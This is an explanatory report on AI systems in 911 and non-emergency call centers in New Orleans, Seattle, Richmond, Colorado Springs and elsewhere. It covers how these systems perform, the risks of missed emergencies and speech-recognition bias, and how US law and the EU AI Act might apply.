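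The alerts did not speed up recognition either. When call-takers could see the alert, the model flagged an arrest about 20 seconds before they recognized it. When the alert was hidden, the gap was 22 seconds. Call-takers seem to have kept asking their usual questions and reached their conclusion at the usual time. An alert that reads only "suspected cardiac arrest" gives them nothing to check. It might be easier to act on if it also showed the words behind the estimate, or a prompt to ask whether the patient was breathing normally.

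Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained call-takers more in how to use the alerts. They also suspected that call-takers had learned from earlier alerts to spot cardiac arrests better without them, which would make the two groups look more alike. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test either.

If call-takers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest caught. Many people would accept that many extra responses for a condition in which minutes matter, provided that the city has enough ambulances.

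The trial is old, and a newer model could produce fewer false alerts. Staff would then have one less reason to ignore them, but a hospital or 911 center would still have to measure both how accurate the alerts are and what staff do with them.

Seattle's figures seem to suggest the opposite, since transfers rose after the prompts began. Call-takers may find it easier to accept a suggestion about a minor complaint, especially when crews are short. If so, their final say offers less protection than the department implies. The more often call-takers follow the prompts, the more they depend on the AI being right, though they get little from prompts they ignore. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a nonprofit, warned in June that human review could weaken if call-takers had incentives to agree with the AI. The department's policy of not penalizing them helps, but a shortage of ambulances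 also gives them an incentive to agree.

### Speech recognition and different callers

The bias the technology officer warned about could enter at the first step, when software turns speech into text. Bender and Muldowney, who write a newsletter critical of AI hype, discussed the Seattle system in June. Bender, a linguist, argues that speech recognition works better for some accents, ages and disabilities than for others, and that developers need to test it on each.

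Emergency calls are also hard to transcribe because callers shout or cry, often beside traffic or on a bad line. A stroke can slur a patient's speech, and someone short of breath may manage only two or three words at a time. Some of the people who most need an ambulance may therefore be among the hardest to transcribe.

The effect of these errors depends on the software's task. Suppose, hypothetically, that it gets 5% of words wrong for one group of callers and 20% for another, and that the errors are spread evenly, although real errors cluster. The New Orleans tool would then miss one "yes" in 20 from the first group and one in five from the second. These misses would take up some of OPCD's time but do callers little harm.

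The transcript of a 200-word description of symptoms would contain 10 wrong words for the first group and 40 for the second. Most of them wouldn't matter, but losing the "not" in "he's not breathing" would reverse the meaning. However, the software may hear a fact more than once, because the caller may repeat it and the call-taker may say it back in a clear voice through a good headset. The share of wrong words therefore doesn't reliably predict the share of wrong prompts.

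In Seattle, a person is already on the line with the caller when the software fails. That is an advantage, but the person may not know that the software has misheard. If it misses "my chest feels tight" and picks up only "I'm tired and my back hurts", it could suggest the nurse line. It could also fail to suggest the nurse line for someone with a minor problem, who would then get the ordinary response.

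The Copenhagen trial is a weak guide to these risks. Blomberg and colleagues did not report results by accent or first language. Someone in cardiac arrest can't make a phone call, so the model analyzed calls made by other people, about half of them relatives and a quarter health care workers. But many people with less serious complaints presumably call for themselves.

Corti has trained its AI for Seattle on the city's own calls, much as OPCD used local recordings. This should help with common local accents, but it helps less with groups that make few calls, because the software has few examples to learn from. A high average accuracy can also hide poor results for those groups. Roesner said she had no idea how the Fire Department had accounted for potential bias.

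A useful test would compare groups of callers by how often the AI suggested the nurse line for someone who turned out to need an ambulance. Evaluators would need to know what happened to the patients. The University of Washington Department of Emergency Medicine's *Data system gives EMS leaders real-time insight into 911 response* (2026) describes a project with the Fire Department that links dispatch data to paramedics' records. The university doesn't say there whether the AI evaluation will use the linked data.

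Even those linked records could miss the patients who matter most, because paramedics create a record only if they reach the patient. A caller who got advice from a nurse or gave up waiting for an ambulance may not have one. To find these people, the evaluators would need AMR's nurse line records, and probably hospital and death records.

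## AI agents on non-emergency lines

A growing number of US 911 centers let AI talk to callers on their non-emergency lines, whereas in Seattle AI listens while a person talks to the caller. People use non-emergency lines to complain about loud music, report an old burglary, find a towed car or ask about city services. The staff who answer these lines often answer 911 too, so a question about parking can keep someone from answering a call about a heart attack.

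The crash-triage tool in New Orleans asks one question and recognizes one answer. A voice agent on a non-emergency line has to work out what the caller wants, then answer a question, take a report or transfer the call, and it also has to recognize emergencies. If it misses one, the caller keeps talking to the AI, whereas the crash-triage tool sends callers it can't understand back to the queue for a person.

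### One call, from greeting to handover

An AI agent on a non-emergency line asks the caller how it can help, transcribes the answer and matches it to a type of call, such as a noise complaint. Virginia Beach, Virginia, prepared for this matching by asking callers to say why they were calling before it transferred them to a person. It used those statements and older data to list common requests in callers' own words, according to the City of Virginia Beach (2024).

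When a caller complains about loud music, the AI agent asks for the address and how long the music has been playing. In Akron, Ohio, staff review the details the AI collects before officers respond, according to *Ohio Police Department Lets AI Answer Non-Emergency Calls*. Their review could catch a missing apartment number, but it is less useful if the complaint was really an emergency, because the call may be over by then.

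Suppose a man calling a non-emergency line mentions that his neighbors have started fighting. KOAA's *The Colorado Springs Police Department is testing an AI agent* reported that the software there should immediately route such a call to a person who answers 911. But if he says "they're really going at it in there", which could also describe a lively party, the software has to infer that he means a fight, while a human call-taker would probably ask him.

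A transfer also depends on someone being free to take the call. In *Aurelian Call Assistant*, Benton County Emergency Services in Washington State promises callers an immediate transfer if a call turns out to be urgent or complex. In Fairfax County, Virginia, a caller who asks for a person joins the queue, according to WTOP's *Fairfax Co. pilots AI for nonemergency 911 calls* (2025). Waiting is reasonable for a caller with a towed car, but a caller reporting a fight needs to skip the queue.

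Some callers have to ask for a person repeatedly before an AI agent transfers them. For OPB's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026), radio host Geoff Norcross tested the agent on the police line in Salem, Oregon, by calling about a stray dog. The agent transferred the call only after he said "dispatcher" three times.

### New Orleans's 311 agent

OPCD's planned 311 agent will do less than Akron's. It will answer questions but can't open service requests, such as a request to fix a streetlight. Fasold told GovTech that half of 311 calls are only for information. The share varies with the kind of line. Fairfax County (2025) classed just over 30% of its non-emergency calls in 2024 as simple questions or requests for information.

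The agent's training data are three years of 311 calls. Fasold described its manner as "customer service-centric, polite" and said it can pronounce Tchoupitoulas, a local street name. It will also have to recognize the name when callers say it. Old calls are useful for learning how residents phrase questions, but they are a poor source of answers because trash schedules and office hours change. OPCD will have to keep the answers current, especially after a hurricane, when many people call and last month's information may be wrong.

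The other half of callers will still need a person or another way to file their request. A caller who describes a broken streetlight and gets a polite reply may hang up believing she has reported it. The agent would have to tell her plainly that it has not opened a request.

The Shreveport Times' *New Orleans using AI to answer 911 calls instead of human dispatchers* (2026) dated the launch to April, but OPCD was still working on the agent in mid-August, according to Axios. The agent may have gone live since then, but residents might not know because OPCD doesn't plan to announce the launch.

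### Emergencies on the wrong line

Fasold is willing to use AI more freely on 311 because he considers a mistake there an inconvenience, whereas one on 911 could kill someone. He is right about most 311 calls, since a resident who is told the wrong trash day, for example, only has to wait for the next pickup.

The argument fails when someone reports an emergency to the wrong number. A woman who smells gas in her building might call 311 to ask who handles it, because she thinks of it as a question for the city. If the AI agent gives her the gas company's office hours, the mistake could be as deadly as one on a 911 call.

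In its first month, Virginia Beach's system identified 3% of non-emergency calls as likely emergencies, which gives a rough idea of how often this might happen. Brazos County, Texas, gets nearly 200,000 non-emergency calls a year. At the same rate, about 6,000 of them, or 16 a day, would be emergencies. If an agent missed one in 100 of these (an invented rate), 60 callers a year would not get the help they needed from it. By comparison, OPCD's audit of the crash-triage tool suggests at most about 12 errors a year.

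The 3% could be too high or too low because it counts the calls that the software flagged, which includes false alarms and omits any emergency the software missed. Some of the callers had also dialed the right number, since Virginia Beach has people outside the city use the non-emergency line to reach its 911 staff about an emergency inside it. New Orleans's 311 handles city services, not police reports, and probably gets fewer emergencies.

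AI could also help people who call a non-emergency line about an emergency. Brian Carrara, who directs the center that serves Salem, told OPB that it had been leaving non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes. Someone with an emergency would be better off with an agent that answers at once and recognizes nine emergencies in ten. But a caller whose emergency the agent misses could be worse off than on hold if it takes a report and leaves them thinking that help is coming.

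Fasold's argument is therefore a good reason to try a voice agent on 311 before 911, but it doesn't make the 311 agent safe. Before launch, OPCD could have staff call the agent and describe emergencies indirectly, as the woman who smells gas would. After launch, OPCD could check whether people called 911 soon after speaking to the agent.

### Colorado Springs

Colorado Springs police first tested a voice agent on April 29, 2026, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Axon, which now owns Carbyne, developed the agent. It is called Sarah, short for "Service, Assessment and Response Assistance Helper". KRDO's *CSPD tests AI agent on non-emergency calls* (2026) reported that the police expected several more tests over a few weeks. *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls* (Smith, 2026) reported that they announced the launch on September 22, nearly five months after the first test.

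Sarah does the first sorting of calls to the police non-emergency number. Deputy Chief John Koch said people call the number for directions or the start time of a basketball game as well as for police matters. During the tests, the usual call-takers stayed at work and monitored the AI alongside Axon's teams. The department had already bought the system, so it had a stake in the tests going well. KOAA did not report the price.

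Koch told KRDO that the department had not discussed using AI for 911 calls, because they require split-second decisions and "human beings have to do that." But Sarah makes one of those decisions whenever it determines whether a caller has an emergency. According to Koch, it checks calls for signs of a disturbance, a fight or other violence. Medical emergencies may be harder to detect, since a caller who feels "a bit off" may not sound alarmed.

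### Brazos County

On November 18, 2025, Brazos County's 911 district began a trial of an AI agent made by Prepared, another Axon company, on the non-emergency line for the city of Bryan and the county's unincorporated areas. The agent speaks English and Spanish and takes calls about things like abandoned vehicles and noise, according to the district's news release in WTAW's *Artificial Intelligence Answering Non-Emergency Calls To The City Of Bryan*. The district hoped to make the system permanent in early 2026, according to KXXV's *Brazos County 911 center introduces AI to handle non-emergency calls*.

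The main safeguard in the trial was a person who followed the AI's conversations and could take over when the software flagged words that suggested an emergency. This protects callers better than software alone, but it uses some of the staff time that the AI is supposed to save. One employee could watch several calls at once but might miss something the software had not flagged.

Patrick Corley, the district's executive director, put the initial cost at $60,000. The Battalion's *New AI system to answer non-emergency 911 line in Brazos County* reported that he said the system could handle the call volume of eight or nine people who each earn close to $75,000. Their combined pay would be about $600,000 to $675,000 a year. Corley doesn't expect to cut staff, so the saving would come from hiring fewer people.

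Corley's comparison seems to assume that the AI can take almost every non-emergency call. If eight or nine people shared 200,000 calls and each worked 1,800 hours a year, they would answer 12 to 14 calls an hour, which leaves little time for anything else. If the AI completed 60% of the calls, it would replace the work of about five people, and at 15% only a little more than one. Even at 15%, the pay saved in a year would exceed the initial cost if monitoring the AI didn't require another employee. Corley spoke after the AI had been used on real calls for about an hour, so his figure is a forecast.

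### Norfolk

AI has handled thousands of non-emergency calls in Norfolk, Virginia, and there is "a good chance" that a caller will reach it, according to *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* (Greene, 2026). The number of calls shows that the city relies on the system, but it doesn't measure how well the system works.

Norfolk's non-emergency line is a harder setting for AI than New Orleans's 311. According to the City of Norfolk's *Calling the Non-Emergency Number*, residents should use it to report parking problems and loud music, as well as burglaries no longer in progress and any crime against a person that is not life-threatening. A man who was punched in the head an hour ago has to decide for himself whether to call that line or 911. If he calls the non-emergency line to report the assault and mentions in passing that he keeps throwing up,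 the AI agent should recognize a possible head injury.

### Richmond's costs and failures

Richmond, Virginia, has a better-documented agent, which went live in April 2025 and runs on Amazon Connect, the call-center software that Virginia Beach also uses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) puts its cost at $46,000 for the contract plus about $6,600 for operation by July 2026. The city had expected operation to cost $24,000 a year. If the charges depend on use, the low operating cost may mean that the AI is doing less than planned.

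The agent uses city-approved information instead of composing its own answers, and transfers callers when it can't answer confidently. This should prevent most invented answers, but it leaves some questions unanswered. When a reporter asked the agent whether it was AI, it replied, "I'm not readily finding the information you requested."

Axios called the line five times. On one call, the agent correctly answered questions about potholes and broken traffic lights and offered to text links to the right services. On another, it seemed to disconnect before the call went through to a dispatcher, and someone with an emergency might have hung up at that point. The agent also offered service in Spanish but then transferred the reporter to a dispatcher who answered in English. The center needed to pass on the caller's language with the call or find an interpreter, and better speech recognition would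 have done little to help.

Five calls are too few to estimate how often such failures occur, but they show that the handover can fail even when the AI has understood the caller.

Richmond officials say the agent has helped staff answer 911 faster. In January 2026, about 93% of 911 callers were answered within 15 seconds, up from roughly 85% the previous year. The AI may have contributed, since it completes 10% to 15% of non-emergency calls and sends another 5% to other agencies. But New Orleans saw a larger rise in 2024, probably because of new staff. Richmond would have to rule out similar causes before crediting the AI.

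Richmond doesn't tell callers that they are speaking to AI, although NENA recommends doing so. Callers in Colorado Springs may not realize it either, and some in Fairfax County didn't. Corley wanted Brazos County residents to know that AI might answer, but a news release reaches only some of them. A short announcement at the start of the call would be more reliable. It would also help callers reach a human, since people are unlikely to ask for one if they think they are already talking to one.

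### What counts as a handled call

Centers publish the share of calls that AI handles more often than any other result. All the figures below come from the agencies that use the systems.

| Place | Share of non-emergency calls | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Richmond, Virginia | 10% to 15% | Calls handled entirely by AI |
| San Diego County, California | Nearly 20% | Calls diverted from dispatchers |
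| Virginia Beach, Virginia | 36% | Calls completed by AI or transferred to other departments |
| Salem, Oregon | 60.7% | Calls "handled" by AI |
| Idaho Falls, Idaho | 62% | Calls handled entirely by AI |

San Diego County's figure is from the first weeks of use, according to GovTech's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). The figures for Virginia Beach and Salem cover only about the first month.

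Part of the spread comes from differences in definition. Richmond's figure rises to between 15% and 20% if it includes calls sent to other agencies, as Virginia Beach's does. The rest may reflect the mix of calls, since an agent that takes noise complaints can complete more calls than one that only provides information. Salem's center had aimed for at least 40%.

A high share of calls handled by an AI agent isn't necessarily a good result. If a center counts every call that ends without a transfer, callers who give up in frustration and emergencies that the agent mistakes for complaints both raise the share. Counts without a total are even less informative, such as the 35,000 calls that an agent in Lake County, Indiana, took within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026).

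The center in Idaho Falls also reported a "success rate" of 94%, according to the television station Local News 8. Because the AI transferred 38% of calls to staff, most of those transfers must count as successes, which makes sense if the agent was right to hand them over. The risk to callers depends on whether the failures in the remaining 6% of calls were misheard street names or missed emergencies.

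## The laws and standards that apply

Few US laws specifically address AI on emergency lines, so OPCD and Carbyne have largely set the crash-triage tool's limits themselves. In spring 2026, Fasold and two Tulane University computer scientists, Aron Culotta and Nick Mattei, knew of no city policy on AI in emergency response, and GovTech reported little national policy. Culotta said it is up to the public to demand transparency and accountability. Dizengof, whose company makes the tool, called for "proper controls" under which a human ultimately decides when and how AI acts.

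### City and state law

New Orleans's debate over AI rules has been about facial recognition. In September 2025 the city put off a decision on expanding its use. AI surveillance was already in use, and the city had to catch up on policy, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Similarly, OPCD had been using the 911 tool for more than two years when Fasold said he knew of no city policy.

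A new city policy might not bind OPCD, because the state legislature created it as a separate district with its own board. The City Council has more influence through the budget, since the city supplies most of OPCD's money. The council could ask for monthly counts of the calls the AI answers before it approves the next contribution. OPCD's board could also turn Fasold's promise not to extend the tool prematurely into a written rule that requires a board vote before any extension.

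The state law that created OPCD dates from 1982, long before software could answer the phone, but more general state laws still apply. Louisiana generally allows one party to a phone call to record it without telling the other, and OPCD is a party to the call whether a person or its software answers.

OPCD doesn't explicitly tell callers that they are speaking to an AI, and GovTech mentions no rule that would require it to.

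A lawsuit against OPCD over a death caused by the AI would face obstacles, because Louisiana law generally protects public bodies from lawsuits over policy choices within their powers, unless the conduct was reckless, intentional or similarly serious. OPCD's decisions to screen repeat calls and to use a 200-meter radius would probably count as policy choices. OPCD would be harder to defend if staff had learned that the software sometimes registered "no" as "yes" and had left it running.

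A family that sued would also have to show that the AI caused the harm. Suppose an injured passenger says "yes", hangs up and dies before anyone finds her. OPCD could argue that every call-taker was busy, so she would have waited in the queue even without the AI. The family could answer that a call-taker would have called her back if she had hung up in the ordinary queue, but the tool recorded her as a witness who needed nothing. The call log and the recording would be important evidence. A claim against Carbyne would also raise the question of whether the software was defective, and its contract with OPCD would probably affect which of them paid.

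Lawsuits can prompt an agency to change its practices, but only after someone has been hurt. A state law could set conditions in advance, such as an announcement at the start of each call handled by AI or an independent audit.

Maryland passed a related law in 2026, though it concerns 311 rather than 911. One of the purposes listed in Maryland General Assembly's *3–1–1 Systems* was a program to use "certain artificial intelligence to answer certain questions and route certain calls" in some counties. The aim was to expand the use of AI on 311 rather than restrict it. The bill became Chapter 434 of that year's laws, but legislators amended it before passing it, and the AI wording may not have survived.

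### Federal law

The United States still had no comprehensive AI statute in August 2026, according to NEMSIS's *A Legal Perspective on the Use of AI in EMS* (2026), a set of slides for ambulance services. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left states free to legislate. A December 2025 executive order then called for a "minimally burdensome" national approach and set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. The order doesn't override state law by itself. If Louisiana passed a law on how its 911 districts use AI, a challenge seems unlikely, since the law would regulate public agencies rather than the AI industry.

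The Federal Communications Commission's 911 rules specify how accurately a mobile carrier must locate a caller, which affects who falls inside the 200-meter circle. But the rules mostly bind phone companies, and a carrier's compliance need not affect what a 911 center does once the call arrives.

Health privacy law may matter less for the New Orleans tool than for other systems. NEMSIS advises ambulance services that they probably need a formal privacy agreement with an outside company before using its AI to handle protected health information. That advice is relevant to Seattle, where the Fire Department runs medical calls through Corti's software. The New Orleans tool's questions cover only the crash, though a caller may answer with medical details. Whether the privacy law covers a 911 center at all depends on the center's role in providing care.

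Federal agencies have also published advice on AI for 911 centers. An overview by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes uses such as reviewing calls for quality and monitoring wildfires. One example is a center in Jefferson County, Colorado, which has used AI since December 2022 and lets it process up to 40% of calls on its administrative lines. CISA suggests that centers use findings from quality reviews to revisit their policies, but a center that ignores this advice breaks no federal rule.

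NTIA calls AI "a decision-support tool" on the page where Fasold describes the New Orleans tool. That describes Seattle's prompts well, since a call-taker can follow or ignore them. It fits New Orleans less well, because no call-taker is on the line when the AI tells a witness that they may hang up.

### Professional standards

Two US organizations, NENA and the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO), write standards for 911 centers. The standards are voluntary unless a state, a contract or the center itself makes them binding. OPCD measures itself against NENA's answer-time standard and reported missing it for much of 2024, but NENA can't fine OPCD for that.

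NENA recommends telling callers when they are speaking with AI, according to *Why AI Needs Public Safety Grade Location Intelligence*, a newsletter from GeoComm, which sells location data to 911 centers. OPCD does not fully follow this advice, unless an obviously artificial voice counts as telling callers.

April Heinze, NENA's vice president for operations and standards, discussed the use of AI on 911 calls in McDowell News' *Emergency assistance*. She said it is important that someone reporting an emergency hears a reassuring and competent human voice. But she also described how a center could temporarily have a computer answer every 911 call from the area of a major crash or wildfire. The computer would ask callers whether they were only reporting that event and whether they had information that first responders needed.

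The version Heinze described is broader than OPCD's because it covers fires as well as crashes and apparently doesn't wait until all call-takers are busy. It is also more careful because it asks callers directly whether they know something useful, while callers using OPCD's tool have to decide that for themselves and stay on the line. Heinze was describing what some centers were trying, not a NENA standard.

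APCO International's page for members, *AI Resources for ECCs and Public Safety Telecommunicators*, offers articles, webinars and federal material to inform 911 professionals. Companies that sell to 911 centers sponsored several of the webinars. The page also links to an NTIA paper based on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders. These resources could help a director decide whether to buy a system, but they don't set a maximum error rate for it or explain how to test it.

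### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers AI used on emergency calls. It doesn't govern New Orleans, where a US agency uses the tool on local callers, but it would apply if Carbyne sold the same tool to an emergency call center in France. It is also a useful outside standard for judging what OPCD is doing.

The Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, meaning they are legal but subject to extra duties. The list, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes systems "intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons". It also includes systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritize their dispatch, and systems that triage emergency patients.

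The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must keep logs and be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The maker must also have a quality management system and assess whether the high-risk system meets the rules before selling it. Makers will have to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has drafted guidance on this, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

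A public agency must assess how such a system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it, as Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (2025). The same should apply to private companies that provide public services, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, so an agency could not avoid the assessment by hiring a contractor. In Seattle, a technology officer's memo raised many of the issues such an assessment would cover, but the Fire Department did not have to follow her recommendations.

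Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for emergency calls now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system already in use by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A European center that introduced the crash-triage tool in 2023, as OPCD did, could have used it for almost seven years before the high-risk rules applied to it.

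The original Act let makers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to look for bias. The amendments extended that permission to agencies that use such systems and to other kinds of AI. It applies only if other data would not be enough, and whoever uses the sensitive data must delete it afterward. This could help with a problem in both US cities, because a company can't measure whether its software works worse for callers with a certain disability unless it knows which callers have it.

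A separate part of the Act requires makers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. This requirement applies whether or not the system is high-risk. Carbyne could argue that the tool's voice is obviously artificial, though it may not be obvious to every caller.

### Would the crash-triage tool be high-risk?

In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of the EU AI Act's high-risk list in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an article by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. But the draft includes examples similar to the systems in New Orleans and Seattle.

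| Example in the draft guidelines | Status under the draft | Closest US system |
|---|---|---|
| AI that listens to a live call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and advises the call-taker | High-risk | Seattle's prompts |
| AI that judges how serious waiting calls are and alerts a call-taker | High-risk | The crash-triage tool, though it does not judge seriousness |
| AI that transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Not high-risk | OPCD's transcription for call-takers |
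| AI that marks exact duplicates in visa files without hiding or ranking them | Can be exempt | The crash-triage tool, though many of the calls it screens never reach a person |

Seattle's system would almost certainly be high-risk. The crash-triage tool is a harder case.

Asking callers "are you calling about this crash?" classifies their calls in the ordinary sense of the word. The software selects callers for the question by location, then sorts their calls into two groups, repeat crash reports and everything else. The group determines what the caller hears next and whether staff call back if the line goes dead. The Act covers emergency calls because a mistake could leave someone without help.

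Carbyne could reply that the callers classify themselves. The software plays a fixed question and recognizes one word, much like a phone menu that asks people to press 1. It doesn't decide whether a call is serious. The Act also refers to systems that "evaluate and classify" calls, so a strict reader might require both, and recognizing a "yes" is hardly an evaluation. The Commission uses the looser phrase "evaluate or classify" in one place in its explanation.

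The comparison with transcription doesn't help Carbyne much. Transcription software also picks out words, but a call-taker then decides what they mean. In New Orleans, the software acts on the word without a call-taker interpreting it first.

OPCD's usual defense, that anyone who doesn't say "yes" goes to a person, would not settle whether its use of AI is high-risk either. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the high-risk list, though it can help to show that the AI's task is minor.

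The tool is less likely to set a priority in the sense of the Act. The law refers to priority in sending responders, and the AI doesn't change the order in which ambulances leave. OPCD has already notified responders about the crash before the first question. When a witness hangs up, everyone behind them moves forward in the phone queue. This affects how soon a call-taker hears about a heart attack, and so how soon an ambulance can leave, but the software has no information about the heart attack.

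An emergency can get no response if the caller hangs up, as when a driver reporting a second crash says "yes" by mistake. This serious failure could be used to argue the other side, but it comes from misclassifying the call, so it fits better under the first part of the definition than the part about priority.

Carbyne's advertising could weaken its position on priority. A system's treatment under the Act depends on its intended purpose, and the law firm Gowling WLG points out that the maker must describe that purpose consistently across all its materials. A disclaimer or a narrow description may not be enough. Carbyne calls the product "Emergency Call Triage" and promotes it as a way to prioritize emergency calls. In 2023, OPCD announced that the technology would let the agency "receive and process the most pertinent information, first." A regulator who read those statements might conclude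 that the product is meant to do more than remove repeat calls from a queue.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

Even a system on the list can be exempt. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out four grounds for exemption, any one of which can be enough. The first is that the system performs "a narrow procedural task", and the Act's introductory text gives detecting duplicates as an example. At first, that seems to describe the crash-triage tool, which handles one kind of incident, asks one question and can't dispatch anyone.

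But the European Commission wants the exemption read narrowly. In its example about visa files, software may find and mark exact duplicates as long as it doesn't hide any documents or label them more or less useful. An official loses nothing by reading only one of two identical passport scans, but two witnesses to a crash may have seen different things. When the second one says "yes" and hangs up, no call-taker hears what they saw, which is closer to hiding a document than to marking it as a duplicate.

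Another ground for exemption covers preparatory work done before a human assessment. This fits callers who answer "no", since a person then handles their calls, but not witnesses who hang up, because no human assessment follows. An exempt system also must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It probably doesn't for most witnesses, because an ambulance is already on its way and their call would not have changed that, but it might for an injured passenger who hangs up.

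A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, which can include their location or movements. The crash-triage tool probably doesn't do this. It uses the caller's location to guess why they are calling, but it then asks them, and it doesn't judge what kind of person they are.

The tool would probably be high-risk under the draft guidelines, mainly because it can take a call out of the queue before a person has heard it. Carbyne would have a stronger case for the exemption if the software only marked likely repeat calls and left every caller waiting for a person. Call-takers could then answer the unmarked calls first, but an injured passenger's call would probably be marked and so answered later. If they answered calls in order of arrival, the tool would save almost no time.

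Carbyne would decide whether to claim the exemption, without needing a regulator's approval first. It would have to document its reasons before selling the system, enter the system in an EU register, and give the documentation to national authorities on request. In its reasons, Carbyne would need to address the case of the injured passenger who says "yes" and hangs up.
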